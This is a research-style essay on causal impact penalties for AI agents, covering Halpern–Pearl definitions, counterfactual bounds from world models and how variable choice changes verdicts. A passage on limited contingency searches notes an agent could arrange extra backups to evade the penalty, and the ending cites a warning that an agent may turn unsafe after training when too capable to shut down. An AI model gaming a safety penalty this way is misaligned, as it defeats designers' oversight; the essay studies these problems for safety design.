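Suppose an agent chooses among ten actions, its penalty covers all 200 variables in the forecast, and it samples 738 contexts. A single decision then requires $10\times 200\times 738$, or about 1.5 million, tests of causation. At a thousandth of a second each, they take about 25 minutes. If the agent learns from a million such decisions, the tests take about 47 years on one processor.

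The but-for penalty requires far less computation than the 2015 definition, because one simulated future with the default action determines the result for every variable. Evaluating ten actions and the default in each of 738 contexts takes 8,118 simulations. The 2015 definition requires a separate search for each variable, since a contingency that shows that the vase depended on the robot may show nothing about the carpet.

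The agent could run the but-for test first. If a variable changes when the default action replaces the real one, the action is a cause and no search is needed. If no causal path leads from the action to the variable, the action is not a cause. A search is needed only for the remaining variables, which the action could have affected but which would have ended up the same under the default action. There may be few of these in a sparse model, but they could include most variables in a model detailed enough for every action to affect almost everything.

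For those variables, the agent could try only small contingencies. With 180 variables, there are 16,291 ways to hold at most two fixed. Any contingency the agent finds proves that the action is a 2015 cause, so limiting the search can only make the penalty too low. Detecting the robot's action as a cause requires holding one variable fixed when the cat is the backup, and two when the backups are a cat and a dog. If a third animal is also ready to break the vase, the search finds no contingency and the robot receives no penalty. An agent trained on this penalty would therefore have a reason to arrange one more backup than the search can cover.

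The designer could close this loophole by applying the full penalty whenever a search ends without an answer. The agent would then also receive the penalty for harmless actions whose effects are hard to analyse. If the search ended without an answer for every action, the penalty would no longer affect the agent's choice.

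## What a learned world model leaves undetermined

The computation estimates so far assume an agent that already has the equations and only has to search them. An agent that learns from experience has something weaker, a *learned world model*. Here the term means only the predictor $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and the action $a$, although, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, it is also used for other things, including video generators and learned simulators. Even a perfect predictor of this kind can leave it completely undetermined whether the agent caused a particular piece of damage.

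### Three levels of causal knowledge

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Here $x$ means "the arm swings", $x'$ means "the arm stays still", $y$ means "the vase breaks" and $y'$ means "the vase survives". A subscript marks an intervention, so $y_x$ means that the vase would break if we made the arm swing.

| Level | Question | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| association | How often do vases break on days when the arm swings? | $P(y\mid x)$ |
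| intervention | How often would vases break if we made the arm swing? | $P(y_x)$ |
| counterfactual | The arm swung and this vase broke. Would it have survived if the arm had stayed still? | $P(y'_{x'}\mid x,y)$ |

Answers at one level do not generally determine the answers at the next. For example, if the cat also breaks vases and the owner runs the robot only when the cat is asleep, vases may break less often on days when the arm swings, even though swinging breaks vases.

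A world model reaches the level of intervention if the agent chose its own actions while learning and based them only on what it recorded. In that case, no hidden factor can have influenced both the action and its result. A model trained on recordings of other people may reach only association, because those people may have acted on things the recordings don't show.

Neither kind of model reaches the counterfactual level. To see why, suppose that the next state is really $f(s,a,u)$, where $u$ is the context. The world model then contains only the sums

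$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{u:\,f(s,a,u)=s'}P(u).$$

The but-for test compares $f(s,a,u)$ with $f(s,a_0,u)$ in the same context $u$, where $a_0$ is the default action. The agent takes only one action in any context, so it never observes both values. Many functions $f$ give the same sums but different answers to the but-for test. The Halpern–Pearl definitions also work within one fixed context, so they have the same problem.

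### Two drugs with the same results

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The safe drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway, so $0.6+0.4\times 0.5=80\%$ recover. The risky drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%. In a trial, 80% of patients would recover with either drug.

They also give a model in which the drugs differ. Half of all patients are robust enough to recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to the safe drug, and 20% are allergic to the risky one, and these traits are independent. Patients given the safe drug die only if they are resistant and not robust, and those patients would also have died untreated. The risky drug kills everyone who is allergic. Half of these patients are robust, so 10% of all patients would die if given the risky drug but live if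 untreated.

Now suppose we have only the trial results for one of these drugs. Let $h$ be the share of patients who would live untreated but die if treated. The recovery rates then fix the size of every other group:

| Untreated | Treated | Share of patients | $h=0$ | $h=0.1$ | $h=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | $0.5-h$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| dies | lives | $0.3+h$ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
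| lives | dies | $h$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| dies | dies | $0.2-h$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

No share can be negative, so $h$ lies between 0 and 0.2, and every value in that range fits the trial perfectly. For a patient who died after treatment, the probability that the treatment was a but-for cause is $h/0.2$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. A larger trial would give more precise recovery rates but would not narrow this range.

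A robot that packs vases for a removal van could face the same problem. If half of the unwrapped vases survive the journey and 80% of the wrapped ones do, the robot's world model doesn't determine whether the wrapping ever broke a vase that would have survived without it, so the expected but-for penalty for wrapping a vase of weight 1 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

### The Tian–Pearl bounds

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) works out how far data can narrow such quantities. The *probability of necessity*, $PN=P(y'_{x'}\mid x,y)$, is the probability that an event was a but-for cause, given that it and the effect both happened. The *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, $PNS=P(y_x,y'_{x'})$, is the probability that $y$ would happen with $x$ but not without it. An agent that has not yet acted needs $PNS$, because this is its expected but-for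 penalty for an effect of weight 1.

If nothing hidden influences both $X$ and $Y$, a condition called *exogeneity*, the bounds are

$$\max[0,\,P(y\mid x)-P(y\mid x')]\ \le\ PNS\ \le\ \min[P(y\mid x),\,P(y'\mid x')].$$

Dividing each side by $P(y\mid x)$ gives the bounds on $PN$. With $x$ for treatment and $y$ for death, the upper bound on $PNS$ is $\min[0.2,0.5]=0.2$ and the lower bound is 0, as in the table. Tian and Pearl prove that we can't tighten these bounds without further assumptions.

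The range for $PNS$ is as wide as the smallest of four probabilities, namely those of the effect happening and not happening under each action. The range shrinks to a single value when the outcome of either action is certain. In the example of the robot and the cat that leaps with probability 0.9, a swing always breaks the vase, so both bounds equal 0.1. The agent can therefore compute its but-for penalty from its world model alone.

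The bounds can also be useful when neither outcome is certain. Suppose vases break on 5% of the days when a robot is idle and on 25% of the days when it cleans. The lower bound on $PN$ is then $(0.25-0.05)/0.25=0.8$, so at least 80% of the breakages on cleaning days would not have happened without the robot. Tian and Pearl write this lower bound as $1-1/RR$, where $RR$ is the *relative risk*, here 5. They note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees a $PN$ above one half, before holding someone responsible.

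Data on people who chose for themselves can narrow the bounds further. Suppose we also have records from a hospital where half the patients chose the drug. Of those who chose it, 40% died, as did 80% of those who declined. From the trial we know that 50% of all patients would die untreated. Those who declined account for 40 percentage points of this, so the other 10 points must come from those who chose the drug. Without the drug, 20% of this group would have died, but 40% did. At least half of their deaths therefore would not have happened without the drug, and $PN$ lies between 0.5 and 1.

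An agent that chose its actions using only what it recorded can't get this extra information from its own record, because that record is equivalent to data from a trial. It could get the information by watching people who act on knowledge it lacks.

These formulas are for yes-or-no outcomes. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the bounds to ordered outcomes, such as whether a vase is whole, chipped or shattered.

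### Assumptions that give a single answer

Tian and Pearl show that exogeneity and *monotonicity* together give a single answer. Monotonicity here means that treatment never kills a patient who would have lived untreated, so $h=0$ and no death is due to the drug. That answer is right for the safe drug but wrong for the risky one. The trial results are compatible with monotonicity for both drugs, so assuming it means assuming the answer. The hospital records would refute it. Under monotonicity, the hospital's overall recovery rate would have to lie between the 50% for untreated patients and the 80% for treated ones, but only 40% of its patients recovered.

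*Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops estimators that assume either monotonicity or conditional independence, and acknowledges that both assumptions may fail in practice.

One can also assume a particular form for the random part of the model. With *Gumbel-max noise*, each possible outcome $i$ of an action gets the score

$$\log p_i+g_i,$$

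where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ under that action and $g_i$ is a random number from a fixed distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score happens. This reproduces any set of probabilities $p_i$. To answer a counterfactual question, we keep the random numbers and change only the probabilities.

For the patients, the score for living minus the score for dying is $\log(0.5/0.5)+g=g$ without treatment and $\log(0.8/0.2)+g\approx g+1.39$ with it, where $g$ is the difference between the two random numbers. Treatment raises this difference, so anyone who would live without treatment would also live with it, and again $h=0$. With two outcomes, Gumbel-max noise implies monotonicity. If we drew new random numbers for each action, the model would predict the same recovery rates, but $h$ would be $0.5\times 0.2=0.1$.

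Richens and colleagues point out that we can measure counterfactuals directly in a simulation, because the state of the noise is known. We can rerun an episode with the same random seed and a different action, but the result depends on how the programmer used the random numbers. A simulator that uses one number to determine whether a patient recovers under either action makes different counterfactual predictions from one that uses a separate number for each action, even if their recovery rates match. When the simulator is a model of the real world, we cannot use the recovery rates to choose between the two versions.

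### When the outcome is partly chance

Perhaps nothing further about the patient decides who lives. In Beckers's nondeterministic models, an equation may give probabilities instead of a value, even when we know all the causes. To answer a counterfactual question, we keep what actually happened under the actual action and draw a new outcome for the alternative. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, show that, with no hidden cause,

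$$PN=P(y'\mid x').$$

For a patient who died after treatment, this is 0.5, the share of untreated patients who live. The expected but-for penalty for treating someone is therefore $0.2\times 0.5=0.1$. Richens and colleagues say that clinical trials usually make the same independence assumption when they report a drug's harms as a difference in risk.

This helps an agent with a world model, because the agent can already predict $P(y'\mid x')$. But the assumption that no cause is hidden is strong. It fails for both drugs, since robustness, resistance and allergy are all hidden causes. Under this assumption, the safe drug gets the same 0.5 as the risky one.

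An arrow in the model can also add a penalty when the action doesn't change the odds of the outcome. Watson and Beckers note that even an ineffective treatment counts as harmful in some cases. If half of patients recover with or without a pill, the pill harms $0.5\times 0.5=25\%$ of patients if the model has an arrow from the pill to recovery, and nobody if it doesn't. Similarly, suppose a robot hums in the next room, and visitors break a vase on 10% of days whether it hums or not. The expected penalty is $0.1\times 0.9=0.09$ if the model has an arrow from the humming to the vase, and zero if it doesn't. A neural network trained to predict everything from the state and the action will usually contain many such arrows with almost no strength, so the agent would be penalized for changing how chance events turned out even when it had barely changed their odds.

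### When a cause is hidden

Nondeterministic models lose their advantage once there may be a hidden cause. Watson and Beckers prove that they then allow exactly the same combinations of $X$, $Y_x$ and $Y_{x'}$ as deterministic models. Any combination from a nondeterministic model can also be produced by a deterministic one in which the hidden cause sorts cases into eight types, one for each set of values of the three variables. Conversely, a deterministic model is a nondeterministic one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. The Tian–Pearl bounds therefore still apply, and for a patient who died they again run from 0 to 1.

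Nondeterministic models do let us state assumptions that make no sense in deterministic ones. Under the *margin condition*, no hidden state makes an outcome more certain than some limit. *Stochastic monotonicity* means that treatment never lowers a patient's chance of recovery, whatever the hidden state, though a treated patient may still be unlucky. Applied to the drug trial, with random assignment, the assumptions give these answers:

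| Assumption | Probability that a patient who died after treatment would have lived untreated |
|---|---|
| random assignment only | 0 to 1 |
| monotonicity, or Gumbel-max noise | 0 |
| no hidden cause, independent chance | 0.5 |
| margin condition, all chances between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| stochastic monotonicity | 0 to 0.71 |
| truth for the safe drug | 0 |
| truth for the risky drug | 0.5 |

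The margin condition excludes the true answer for the safe drug, and nothing in the trial data shows this. Watson and Beckers acknowledge the general problem that their test shows only whether *some* model fits the data and satisfies the condition, not whether the true model does.

In their experiments, the margin condition made the range for $PN$ much narrower when they knew the right limit. They fitted a model of how education affects income, with age as a common cause, and then hid the ages. The range was 0.344 wide with no assumption and 0.069 wide under the margin condition, with the limit taken from the fitted model. They call this limit optimistic because they had reduced age to two categories, and the real hidden causes are surely more varied.

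### Penalizing the upper bound

An agent may not need the exact harm to make a decision, and Richens and colleagues suggest replacing the harm in its objective with the upper bound. This guarantees that the agent never accepts more harm per unit of benefit than the designer allows. For either drug, treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.3 and the upper bound on harm is 0.2. With harm aversion $\lambda$, the agent treats only if $0.3>0.2\lambda$, so for $\lambda$ above 1.5 it withholds even the safe drug, which never harms anyone. It also has no reason to prefer the safe drug, since the benefit and the bound are the same for both.

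Assuming stochastic monotonicity lowers the upper bound on harm to about 0.143, and the agent then treats for any $\lambda$ below 2.1. Watson and Beckers work through a similar case from a debate about personalized medicine, in which 49% of treated and 21% of untreated patients recover. With $\lambda=2$, treatment is justified if it harms fewer than 14% of patients. The upper bound on harm is 21% from the trial alone and 16% with observational data added, so the decision remains open. Assuming stochastic monotonicity lowers the bound to 11.5%, so treatment is justified.

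Using upper bounds in an impact penalty makes the agent cautious wherever it predicts badly. The designer may want this, but the penalty could then depend more on how noisy an outcome is than on what the agent did. If a vase breaks with probability one half whatever the robot does, the upper bound on the expected but-for penalty is 0.5 for every action other than the default. A robot that dusts a shelf across the room would receive this penalty unless the model has no path from the dusting to the vase.

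### Observing how the effect came about

Doctors can often distinguish the two drugs by watching the patient die. A model with intermediate events makes use of this. Let $T$ mean that the patient takes the risky drug, $Q$ that an allergic reaction kills the patient, $D$ that the disease does, and $E$ that the patient dies. For an allergic patient who isn't robust,

$$Q=T,\qquad D=\neg T,\qquad E=Q\vee D.$$

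The drug kills this patient, whom the disease would otherwise have killed. This is preemption with the same equations as the light switch, so under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition the drug is again a cause of the death. The drug is also a cause if the patient is robust, because the death then depends on it directly. The safe drug is never a cause, since every patient who dies after taking it dies of the disease, which would have progressed the same way without it.

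Once we know that the reaction killed the patient, the probability that the drug was an actual cause is 1. We still don't know whether it was a but-for cause, because we don't know whether this patient would have survived the disease. If doctors could test for the allergy beforehand, they could find out how often allergic patients recover untreated. Without such a test, the probability that the drug was a but-for cause could still be anything from 0 to 1.

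Here the actual cause is easier to learn than the but-for cause, because it depends on steps whose outcomes are certain. The reaction occurs only with the drug and is always fatal. An agent that observes such steps can sometimes determine what it caused without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Its model needs a variable for each step, and whoever builds the model chooses the variables.

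### Learning actual causes from experience

*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tries to infer actual causes from recorded states without the true equations. It starts from the problem that the but-for test counts too many things as causes, as it did when it made standing still a cause of every unbroken vase. When a robot pushes a block across a table, the position of every other object in the room is a but-for cause of the push succeeding, because any of those objects could have been in the way.

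Their definition of a *functional actual cause* excludes the distant objects. It divides the possible states into regions and gives each region a list of the variables that the outcome depends on there. It uses the division that makes these lists shortest on average. An event can be a cause only if its variable is on the list for the region containing the actual state. In a small test with a mover and an obstacle on a line, the obstacle was a cause only when it was directly in the mover's path.

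Trying every division is possible only in tiny worlds, so they trained two neural networks together. One network, $h$, looks at a state $s_i$ and selects a list of variables, $b_i=h(s_i)$. The other, $f$, predicts the outcome $y_i$ using only the variables on that list. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i\Bigl(|b_i|+\beta\,\lVert f(s_i,b_i)-y_i\rVert\Bigr),$$

so a variable stays on the list only if the prediction gets sufficiently worse without it.

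They compared this method, called JACI, with three others. These look for variables to which a predictor's output is sensitive (gradients), variables to which it pays attention, or variables whose random replacement changes the prediction. The environments included artificial ones built from random vectors, a task in which a robot pushes a block among obstacles, and a small version of the video game Breakout. The table gives the percentage of errors in identifying causes:

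| Environment | JACI | Gradients | Attention | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random vectors, one possible cause | 3.6 | 8.8 | 48 | 42 |
| random vectors, three possible causes | 4.5 | 41 | 47 | 44 |
| random vectors, chain of three variables | 9.3 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| block pushing | 13 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
| Breakout | 3.6 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

JACI did better than the others in all of these, although with 20-dimensional vectors its lead over gradients was negligible (7.7% compared with 8.0%). The ball in Breakout rarely touches anything, so a method that never reported a contact would also make few errors there. Chuck and colleagues add that, without careful tuning, JACI can end up listing every variable or none.

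This approach is attractive for an impact penalty because it works with continuous positions, which the searches over contingencies do not handle well. It may also avoid penalizing a robot for the survival of every vase it could have smashed, because the states in which nothing touches a vase can form a region where the robot isn't on the vase's list. In the robot and cat example, the vase's list should include the arm at the moment it strikes, but not the cat, which is still in the air.

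But the experiments tested only whether one thing affected another directly, not whether the method could trace damage back to an action many steps earlier. In the two games, the correct answers came from the simulator's record of which objects interacted. Linking the lists from step to step would give a chain of production much like a NESS chain, so a measure built on it would probably penalize the router for the cracked doorstep. The method also learns from observation alone. If two robot arms always move together, a list with either arm on it predicts the broken vase equally well, so the data don't determine which arm belongs on the list.

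Researchers are also beginning to study counterfactuals over many time steps. Watson and Beckers cite a 2026 workshop paper by Jessica Lally and others that bounds counterfactual transitions when a single hidden cause affects the whole sequence. Watson and Beckers' own results cover only one cause and one effect.

### World models inside capable agents

An agent may contain a world model even if nobody built one into it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that can pursue many goals. Such an agent chooses an action based on its goal and the history so far. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, and the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The environment must be finite and fully observed, with fixed rules, and every state must be reachable from every other.

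The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

To estimate a probability, we give the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Its choice shows which way is more likely to succeed, and combining its choices across different goals gives the estimate. For $P=0.2$, $\delta=0.1$ and $n=101$, the error is at most 0.06. The proof requires goals with more than one step. If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices provably put no useful limit on the probabilities.

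This helps with an impact penalty that uses an inaction baseline, because a designer could in principle extract the required predictions from an agent trained without an explicit model. It helps less with rare damage, because for an event with probability one in 10,000, the same $n$ and $\delta$ allow an error of about 0.0015, which is 15 times the event's probability. Richens, Abel and colleagues note that an agent need not learn such unlikely transitions unless it comes closer to the best possible performance or can handle longer goals.

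The theorem recovers only $P(s'\mid s,a)$, so it provides no counterfactuals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments, where hidden causes are more of a concern, but transition probabilities alone would not distinguish the two drugs there either.

An agent can get better at these goals without learning the difference between the safe drug and the risky one, because its probability of achieving them depends only on the transition probabilities and its choices. If the state records only whether each patient lives, an agent that achieves these goals perfectly with the safe drug would do just as well with the risky one by making the same decisions. These goals include "Cure the patient" but not "Don't kill anyone who would have lived," because two hospitals with identical records can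 differ in whether the agent achieved the latter.

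## How the choice of variables changes the verdict

Two structural-equation models can both correctly predict the result of every intervention on their variables and still yield different verdicts about who broke a vase, because they contain different variables. An agent that knew every equation and every counterfactual could therefore still be unsure what it had caused.

### The vase without the hits

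The full vase model has variables for the arm's hit ($RH$) and the cat's hit ($CH$). Suppose a modeller leaves them out and writes

$$V=R\vee(C\wedge\neg R),\qquad R=C=1.$$

This equation is correct, since it gives the same $V$ as the full model for every combination of $R$ and $C$. But it simplifies to $V=R\vee C$, which is also the equation for an arm and a cat that hit the vase at the same instant, so the model no longer records that the arm arrived first.

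The definitions therefore give the same answers as they did for simultaneous blows. The swing and the leap are each a cause under the 2001 and 2005 Halpern–Pearl definitions and under Lee and Bareinboim's productive causation, and each is part of a cause under the 2015 definition. In the full model, the 2001 and 2005 definitions excluded the cat by forcing $CH$ back to 0, which is impossible here because $CH$ is no longer in the model.

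A penalty that covers parts of causes still applies to the robot, but it would also apply if the cat had broken the vase and the robot's arm had then swept through the pieces. The equation in that case is $V=C\vee(R\wedge\neg C)$, which again simplifies to $R\vee C$. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model can single out one of two candidate causes only if some variable takes a different value depending on which of them was responsible. In a court case, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered the body.

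### The robot as a switch

Lee and Bareinboim simplify the model further by taking the backup as given. With $C=1$ fixed in the background, the equation becomes

$$V=R\vee\neg R.$$

If the model leaves out the circuits, a switch that sends current through one of two circuits has the same equation as the robot case. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore treat the two cases alike, so if it doesn't count the switch as a cause, it can't count the robot as one. Lee and Bareinboim infer that the model has to represent whatever distinguishes preemption from switching, and they recommend adding the intermediate steps that led to the effect.

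For their own definition, the intermediate steps are not enough. If we restore $RH$ and $CH$ but keep the cat's leap in the background, both hits change when the arm stays still, so neither can serve as a witness. The vase breaks anyway, and the robot is excused. The table shows which events count as causes of the breakage, depending on the variables included besides $R$ and $V$:

| Other variables | 2001 and 2005 | 2015 | Lee and Bareinboim |
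|---|---|---|---|
| $C$, $RH$, $CH$ | swing | swing | swing |
| $C$ | swing and leap | each is part of a cause | swing and leap |
| $RH$, $CH$ | swing | swing | neither |
| none | neither | neither | neither |

All four models correctly predict what would happen to the vase if the robot kept still.

### A finer description of the outcome

Changing the outcome variable can have the same effect as adding intermediate variables. In an example from Lee and Bareinboim, Alice and Bob each send a file to a server. If only one of them sends a file, the server stores it. If both do, the result depends on the server's policy:

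| Policy | Stored file | Cause of that outcome |
|---|---|---|
| keep the first file | Alice's | Alice |
| keep the last file | Bob's | Bob |
| merge the files | both | Alice and Bob |

The but-for test alone gives these answers. Under the first policy, the server would have held Bob's file if Alice had sent nothing, but it would have held Alice's file whether or not Bob sent his. If we record only whether the server holds *some* file, all three policies give $E=X_1\vee X_2$, where $X_1$ means that Alice sends her file and $X_2$ means that Bob sends his. This is the equation for two simultaneous blows, and both senders are causes under Lee and Bareinboim's definition.

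We can describe the vase in the same way, as whole, broken by the arm or broken by the cat. The outcome now depends on the swing, because without it the cat would have broken the vase. A designer could therefore penalize the robot without looking for a contingency. But the same change also makes switches such as the router count as causes. If we describe the doorstep as cracked by a parcel from the north or from the south, the router is a cause even under Lee and Bareinboim's definition.

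An outcome described in enough detail has far too many causes. If the outcome is the vase breaking at exactly 3:00:07, anyone who delayed the robot by a second is a cause. Lee and Bareinboim reply that the question we ask determines the right level of detail. "Why did the vase break?" contrasts a broken vase with a whole one, so the exact second does not matter. The designer of a penalty has to choose the contrast in advance. If the contrast is between broken and whole, the outcome again has two values, and we need the hits to show that the robot was responsible.

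### Can more variables reverse the verdict again?

Adding the hits to the coarse model changed the cat from a cause to a non-cause. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, asks whether further variables could change it back. He considers only *conservative extensions*, which add variables without changing the result of any intervention on the old ones.

Even with this restriction, the verdict can alternate forever under the 2005 definition. As an illustration of his construction, suppose a robot hums in the next room ($H=1$) while a visitor breaks the vase ($V=1$) for unrelated reasons. We add variables one at a time, each with the actual value 1:

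| Variable added | When the vase survives | Is the humming a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| none | never, in this context | no |
| $X_1$ | $H=0$ and $X_1=0$ | yes |
| $Y_1=X_1$ | $H=0$ and $X_1=Y_1=0$, or $H=1$ and $X_1\neq Y_1$ | no |
| $X_2$ | as above, or $H=0$ and $X_2=0$ | yes |

$X_1=0$ might mean that the visitor can't bear silence and would leave if the humming stopped. If we hold $X_1$ at 0, the breakage depends on the humming. $Y_1$ blocks this witness, because the 2005 definition requires the vase to break even when we impose only part of the contingency. If we set $Y_1$ to 0 but return $X_1$ to 1, the two variables disagree, and the vase survives although the robot hums. $X_2$ then provides a new witness, which $Y_2$ can block, and so on.

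The 2015 definition never makes the humming a cause by itself here, because we can hold the added variables only at 1. But the humming still alternates in the same way between being *part* of a cause and not being part of one. After we add $X_1$, the humming and $X_1=1$ are jointly a cause. After we add $Y_1$, $X_1=1$ is a cause by itself, because we can hold $Y_1$ at 1 and change $X_1$. The minimality clause therefore excludes the humming until we add $X_2$. This alternation affects any penalty that covers parts of causes.

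Halpern calls the result disconcerting but does not think it is a problem in practice. A child may first believe that throwing a rock is enough to shatter a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. He argues that few further discoveries should matter, because most new variables make a difference only in highly abnormal circumstances, and we would probably have noticed the others already. He then proves that adding variables can't turn a single event from a non-cause into a cause if every world in which a new variable violates its equation is too abnormal to serve as a witness. Adding variables can still turn a cause into a non-cause.

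This condition does not change the 2005 verdict on the robot if $C$ was in the model from the start and a cat that stays put is normal enough. The witness is then a world with no swing and no leap, in which both hits follow their equations. The 2015 definition requires the kind of witness that Rosenberg and Glymour objected to, in which a cat that never misses does miss. The condition that stabilises the verdict therefore also prevents the swing from being a cause by itself under the 2015 definition.

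Lee and Bareinboim show that, under their definition, Halpern's construction does not make the verdict alternate endlessly. The verdict can still change more than once, as it did for the router when we added a variable for whether the south road was open and then another for whether the north road was open. After the second change, by their theorem, a two-valued switch stays excused as long as it still appears directly in the equation for the effect. They leave open whether verdicts are stable in general.

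### Criteria for a good model

Halpern and Hitchcock do not think there is a single correct set of variables, but they give reasons for preferring some models to others.

They judge whether a model has enough variables by its causal paths, and suggest that new variables change verdicts only when they change the pattern of those paths. Adding a small brush fire between a lightning strike and a forest fire only adds a step to an existing path. Adding $RH$ and $CH$ to the vase model creates a new path, from the swing through the arm's hit to the cat's failure to hit. If the verdict stops changing as we add variables, we have a strong reason to accept the model we had when it stopped.

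Variables also need enough values. In one example, a homeowner has to push hard to open a stuck door. A variable for whether he pushes hard is enough to explain why the door opens, but if any push sets off an alarm, the model also needs a value for a gentle push. Without that value, a robot's model could not represent the alarm as a consequence of a gentle push.

Different variables must be logically independent, so that we can set them separately, and the values of a single variable must exclude one another. If we use one variable for who hit the vase, with the values "robot" and "cat", the model can't represent a world in which neither hit it, so the breakage doesn't depend on the swing under any contingency in the model.

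They apply the independence rule to a train that takes one of two tracks to a station. A train can't be on both tracks at once, so variables for its presence on each track are not independent. They recommend variables for whether each track is blocked. Let $O_1$ and $O_2$ mean that the north and south roads are open. For the vase, let $G$ mean that a swinging arm would reach it. Then

$$Y=(S\wedge O_1)\vee(\neg S\wedge O_2),\qquad V=(R\wedge G)\vee C.$$

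If the chosen process works ($O_1=G=1$), these are the same equation with different variable names, $Y=S\vee O_2$ and $V=R\vee C$. They differ when the process fails. A parcel sent up the north road doesn't arrive if the road is closed, but the cat still breaks the vase if the arm misses it.

Lee and Bareinboim's definition can use this difference. Under its asymmetry condition, an action is not a cause if the alternative action would have been a cause in the same way. If the router had chosen the south road, we could make the crack depend on that choice by imagining the north road closed. If the arm had stayed still, we could save the vase only by removing the cat, and that would save it without a swing. The definition therefore counts the robot as a cause but not the router. The designer can then follow one rule in both cases and include, for each process that could produce the effect,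 a variable for whether it would work. If two AI systems back each other up, and each takes over whenever the other fails, the definition also counts each as a cause of its own share of the work.

### Gallow's model-invariant theory

Gallow tries to make the verdict independent of the choice of variables in *A model-invariant theory of causation* (2021). His draft *Causation, Production, and Dependence* requires that any two correct models containing both the cause and the effect give the same answer. It lists the definitions of Hitchcock, Halpern, and Halpern and Pearl among those that fail this requirement.

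To decide which models are correct, he first requires every equation to allow its variable to take each of its values. This rules out $V=R\vee\neg R$, because under that equation the vase could never survive. We may remove a background condition if the remaining equations still meet this requirement. We may remove an intermediate variable if the same is true and the variable has a single direct cause and at most one direct effect, which that cause does not also affect directly.

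The vase shows how much this demands. Suppose the swing itself stops the cat, so that $CH=C\wedge\neg R$. We may remove $C$, which leaves

$$RH=R,\qquad CH=\neg R,\qquad V=RH\vee CH.$$

We can then remove $CH$ as well, which leaves $RH=R$ and $V=RH\vee\neg R$. Under the 2015 definition, the swing was a cause as long as we could hold $CH$ at 0. Now we can hold only $RH$, at its actual value of 1, and the vase breaks whatever the robot does, so the swing is no longer a cause.

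Gallow's solution does not need $CH$. He looks at one equation at a time, with its inputs at their actual values. The breakage depends on the arm's hit and the hit depends on the swing, so a chain leads from the swing to the breakage. But not every such chain makes its first event a cause of its last. In one of his examples, a dog bites Michael's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left, and it stops. The taxi stops because he hailed it rather than doing nothing, but the bite explains only why he used his left hand rather than his right. These contrasts don't match, so the bite did not cause the taxi to stop.

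But the three equations left after we removed $C$ are the same as those of the light switch. Gallow wants the preempting event to be a cause and the switch not to be, so he can distinguish them only by the default values that his models also specify. In his theory, a cause transmits a departure from a default to its effect. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, call this theory the strongest competitor to their own, though they conclude that theirs agrees better with our causal judgments. Using Gallow's theory for an impact penalty brings back the problem of choosing defaults.

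Gallow also has to reject the coarse model $V=R\vee C$ as incorrect, because it represents the robot and the cat as affecting the vase along separate paths. An agent that had learned this model would correctly predict the result of every intervention on $R$ and $C$, so testing those predictions would not reveal the mistake.

### Features that are not events

A learned model may use variables that nobody chose. A neural network stores the state of the world as a list of numbers, called features, and training adjusts the network to predict well, whether or not each feature stands for an event.

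To see what can go wrong, suppose a network represents the two hits with the features

$$N=RH+CH,\qquad D=RH-CH.$$

This loses no information, because $RH=(N+D)/2$ and $CH=(N-D)/2$. The vase breaks if $N\geq 1$. In the actual events, $N=1$ and $D=1$. If the arm stays still, the cat hits instead, so $N$ is still 1 and $D$ becomes $-1$. Under the 2015 definition, showing that the robot was a cause requires holding the cat's hit at 0, but the network has no feature for that hit. Holding $N$ at 1 guarantees that the vase breaks, and holding $D$ at 1 doesn't affect whether it breaks. The swing and the leap are therefore each only part of a cause, as they were when the model had no variables for the hits. Under the 2005 definition and Lee and Bareinboim's definition, each is a full cause.

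We could also treat the whole state at each time step as a single variable. Holding any later state at its actual value would then block all the action's effects from that point on. If we hold nothing fixed, the definition reduces to the but-for test, and the robot is not penalized for breaking a vase that would have broken anyway. A penalty based on the 2015 definition therefore needs a model that divides the state into parts corresponding to the events that matter.

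Overwriting features can also produce states that never occurred in training. If we set $N=1$ and $D=0$, the arm and the cat have each made half a hit. No observation has tested what the network predicts from that state.

### When every action affects everything

A learned model also changes as the agent improves. Arbital considers a penalty that counts the variables an action affects. During training, the agent may have a small model in which most actions affect only a few things. Suppose carrying a cup affects 3 of the model's 20 variables and pulling down a shelf affects 15, so the penalty favours carrying the cup. Later the agent may learn, correctly, that every movement has some tiny effect on everything it can reach. If its model now has a million variables, both actions affect all of them and receive the same penalty, so the penalty no longer influences the choice between them.

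Arbital warns that such an agent could be safe throughout training and become unsafe afterwards, possibly when it is already too intelligent for anyone to shut down. Definitions of actual causation do not remove the danger. Every but-for cause is also a cause under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions, so switching to one of them cannot lower a but-for count that has reached its maximum. Halpern's reassurance about new variables is also weaker here, because it relies on people having already noticed most of what matters, and this agent may discover much that they have missed.

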